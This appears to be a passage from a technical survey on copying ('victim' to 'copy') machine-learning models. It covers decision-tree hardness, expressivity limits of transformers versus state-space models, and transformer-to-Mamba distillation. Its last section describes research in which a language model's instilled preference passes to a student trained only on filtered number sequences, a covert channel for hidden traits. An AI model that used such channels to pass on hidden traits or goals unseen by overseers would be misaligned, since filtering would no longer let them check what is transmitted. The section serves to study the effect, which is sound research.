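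*Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) strengthens the NP-hardness result for someone who can only query the model, by showing that the task stays hard even if the tree may be larger than the smallest one by any constant factor. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) considers a single classifier and trees built from a chosen set of simple tests, and proves that exactly one of three cases holds. In the first, trees can't approximate the classifier to every accuracy. In the second, they can, but no limit on their size depends only on the accuracy and holds for all input distributions. In the third, one fixed size is enough for every distribution and every accuracy. The third case always holds when there are finitely many inputs and the tests can tell them apart, though for the majority vote the fixed size is enormous.

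Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, added a guarantee for converting networks into graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points of a graph. The victim computes an algorithm on n points, each holding one bit. In each of l rounds, every point updates its bit using a shared rule, a decision tree of depth r, and the last point's final bit is the answer. If the victim's activations linearly encode simplified versions of this algorithm, a converter can recover the rule. The running time is polynomial in 2^(nrl), among other quantities. With ten points, two rounds and a rule of depth three, 2^(nrl) is about 10¹⁸, so the guarantee is useful only for very small graphs.

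Le and Weber also show that an ordinary decision tree can be the wrong kind of model to copy a classifier into. The task is to decide whether a path of at most two steps joins two given points in a graph. Suppose these two points aren't directly connected, and each of the other n − 2 points is connected to exactly one of them. There are 2^(n−2) such graphs, and the answer for all of them is "no". To rule out a path through each of the other points, an exact tree has to check that point's missing connection. Any two of these graphs differ in which connection is missing for at least one point, so they can't share a leaf. For 30 points, the tree needs at least 268 million leaves.

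However, the result concerns exact computation. If each connection is present with probability one half, a path of at most two steps almost always exists, so a tree that always outputs "yes" is right on 99.98% of graphs with 30 points.

### Sequence models

Models that read text provide a modern case of incomparable families. A transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps a record of every token it has read, and its attention layers compare the current token with all earlier ones. A recurrent network keeps only a state of fixed size, which it updates with each token. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba are recurrent too, but each layer updates its state h by a linear rule,

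hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ,

which makes them easier to train in parallel.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that no model with a fixed-size state can repeat long random strings. After reading the string, the model is in one of |S| possible states, and each state leads to one output. It can therefore reproduce at most |S| of the Dᴸ strings of length L over an alphabet of D tokens, so its error is at least 1 − |S|/Dᴸ. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can hold about 2,050 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. On random strings of 2,100 tokens, the chance of a perfect copy is at most 2⁻⁷⁸⁰. The proof only counts states, so it requires no unproven assumption.

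A two-layer transformer can copy a string by finding where the last n tokens it wrote occur in the original and writing the token that comes next. This fails only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice in the original. In a random string of 1,000 letters, the chance that any eight-letter sequence repeats is below 1 in 200,000. The transformer needs barely any more weights to copy a longer string, but it does need a longer record of past tokens.

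Recurrent networks have an advantage when a task needs a small memory and many consecutive updates. Suppose a document describes a long series of swaps among five balls, and the task is to say where each ball ends up. The balls have only 120 possible arrangements, so a one-layer recurrent network can store the current one and update it after each swap. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that, assuming a standard conjecture, S4 and Mamba cannot do this for arbitrarily long documents. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier shown the same limit for transformers.

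The conjecture is that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that each number they compute has on the order of log n bits for an input of length n. Tracking five swapped objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, by a 1989 theorem of Barrington. If a fixed-depth transformer with this precision solved it at every input length, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

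The conjecture still stands, but a proof does not seem close. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) calls it standard. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), proving superpolynomial lower bounds for TC⁰ remains a central open problem, and researchers lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three.

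The limit also depends on how theorists model a transformer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that transformers cannot even compute parity if attention may select only one earlier position, and that versions that average over several positions are stronger.

| Task | Transformer, fixed depth | S4 or Mamba, fixed depth | Nonlinear recurrent network |
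|---|---|---|---|
| Copy random strings longer than the state can hold | yes | no | no |
| Track five swapped objects at every length | no, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | no, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | yes |

Transformers and nonlinear recurrent networks can therefore each do a task the other cannot, although one direction rests on the conjecture. The table doesn't establish the same for transformers and Mamba, because it has no task that Mamba can do and a transformer cannot. Recurrence alone is not enough to track state, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) also points out. Merrill and colleagues made S4 able to track state with a modest change that makes the whole matrix Aᵢ depend on the input.

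### How far the limits matter in practice

Both theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, but a copier is tested on inputs of limited length. A transformer can track swaps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 swaps take only ten rounds. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that trained language models learn procedures much like this one. Some of the models first rule out half of the arrangements by checking whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

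A transformer can also write out intermediate results and read them back, which lets it perform more consecutive steps than it has layers. *Learning to Read Events* tested ten language models on five documents, each with 1,000 events in which items changed rooms. When the models reasoned in text alone, three solved all five documents and five solved at most one.

Merrill and colleagues trained models on three multiplication tasks, each with 60 possible states, and looked for the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy. A nonlinear recurrent network needed one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on two of the tasks. One of those two tasks is in TC⁰, so the conjecture cannot explain why it required more layers. Either these models can solve only some of the problems in TC⁰, or a solution with few layers exists and training doesn't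 find it.

The copying experiments by Jelassi and colleagues show a similar mixture of causes. Transformers with about 160 million parameters learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model needed. When models were trained on strings of at most 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings became longer, while one transformer remained nearly perfect at 1,000 tokens. Among models already trained on ordinary text, a transformer with 410 million parameters was better at looking up numbers in a phone book of 70 or more entries than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The larger Mamba models had enough bits in their state to hold such inputs, so learning error caused much of their failure.

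The order of the input also mattered. When the item to look up came before the text rather than after it, the fixed-state models could ignore everything else, and they handled longer inputs perfectly. If a test set contained only such questions, the two families would appear able to copy each other.

### Turning transformers into recurrent models

Developers have an incentive to attempt the conversion anyway, because a transformer's memory use grows with the length of its input. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes several methods, including MOHAWK, which converts a transformer into a Mamba-2 model by first matching the matrices that mix information between tokens, then the hidden states, and finally the outputs. The conversion used 3 billion tokens, and the resulting model outperformed earlier open recurrent language models of similar size.

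| Method | Result reported in the survey | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llamba (1–8 billion parameters) | can match its Llama-3 teachers | 0.1% of the original compute |
| Low-rank linearization | within 1% of the teacher on MMLU at 8 billion parameters | up to 405 billion parameters within a day |
| Liger | 93% of the teacher's performance | 0.02% of the original tokens |

These figures measure task performance rather than agreement, and some of them overstate how close the student comes to its teacher. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. If a teacher scored 65%, a student with 93% of that score would have 60.5%, which is only 89% of the teacher's lead over guessing. MMLU's short questions also don't require a model to retrieve exact details from a long text, the task where a fixed-size state is the greatest handicap. High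 scores therefore show that general knowledge transfers well, but they are weak evidence that the student can copy or retrieve details from a long text.

One remedy is a hybrid that keeps some attention. *The Mamba in the Llama* (Wang, Paliotta and colleagues, 2024) kept a quarter of the attention layers and replaced the rest with Mamba layers. The hybrid performed comparably to the original model on chat benchmarks. Later work, such as *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), addresses the remaining weakness.

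Reasoning took longer to test. In February 2025, *Thinking Slow, Fast* (2025) called the transfer of strong reasoning between architectures an open question. Two months later, *M1* (2025) raised the question again for models distilled from DeepSeek R1 and partly answered it. Its hybrid Mamba model matched R1-distilled transformers of similar size on competition mathematics.

Most of these methods start from the teacher's weights or use its internal activations. In *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the student to match the teacher's attention as well as its predictions, which helped most when training data was limited. A copier who sees only the teacher's text cannot use this information and would probably need far more data to do as well.

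### Larger and smaller members of one family

A wider network can always reproduce a narrower one of the same depth. The reverse is harder, but a poor small copy doesn't prove that the small network lacks capacity. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) distilled an image classifier with a state of 384 numbers into models with smaller states. The distilled models did worse the smaller their state was, and performance dropped clearly at the smallest sizes. Models that reached the same sizes by gradual compression during training kept performing well, so good classifiers existed at those sizes but distillation didn't produce them.

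A better teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) kept the size of a small image network fixed while enlarging its teacher. The student improved at first and then got worse. Distilling the large teacher into a medium-sized network, and then that network into the small one, worked better than distilling the large teacher directly into the small network. An intermediate step cannot change which functions the small network can compute, so the gain must have come from easier training.

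In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in language models. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its amount of training data and its teacher's loss. Beyond a certain point, a stronger teacher makes the student worse, which they attribute to a gap in learning capacity rather than in size alone. They also found that training a teacher for only one student is generally a worse use of compute than training the student on ordinary data.

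The earlier limits on agreement explain only part of this. As the teacher improves, the small student must eventually disagree with it more, but the student's own accuracy falls only if matching the teacher leads training to a worse student than it would otherwise have found.

### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

A copy can also acquire properties of its victim that are not visible in the victim's answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain number sequence, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

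The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A smaller experiment separated the effect of starting weights from that of model family. The researchers gave an MNIST teacher network three extra outputs that played no part in its training on digits. A student with the teacher's starting weights learned to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise, and could then classify more than half of the real digits correctly. A student with the same architecture but different starting weights did not gain this ability.

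A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's training changed the shared starting weights θ₀ by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the recorded outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about JΔ, and a gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, for some small step size η > 0. The overlap of this step with the teacher's own change is

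Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the recorded outputs are about, and it usually moves partly in the same direction. It thus picks up some of what the teacher learned, even if that is unrelated to the queries. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the difference in their outputs no longer depends only on Δ, and the argument fails.

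The ordering of families is based only on which answers a model can give, so it does not capture this kind of inheritance. A second network may belong to the same family as the victim and still not pick up its hidden traits. An SVM or naive Bayes copy shares no starting weights with a network, so it can learn only what can be inferred from the network's answers.
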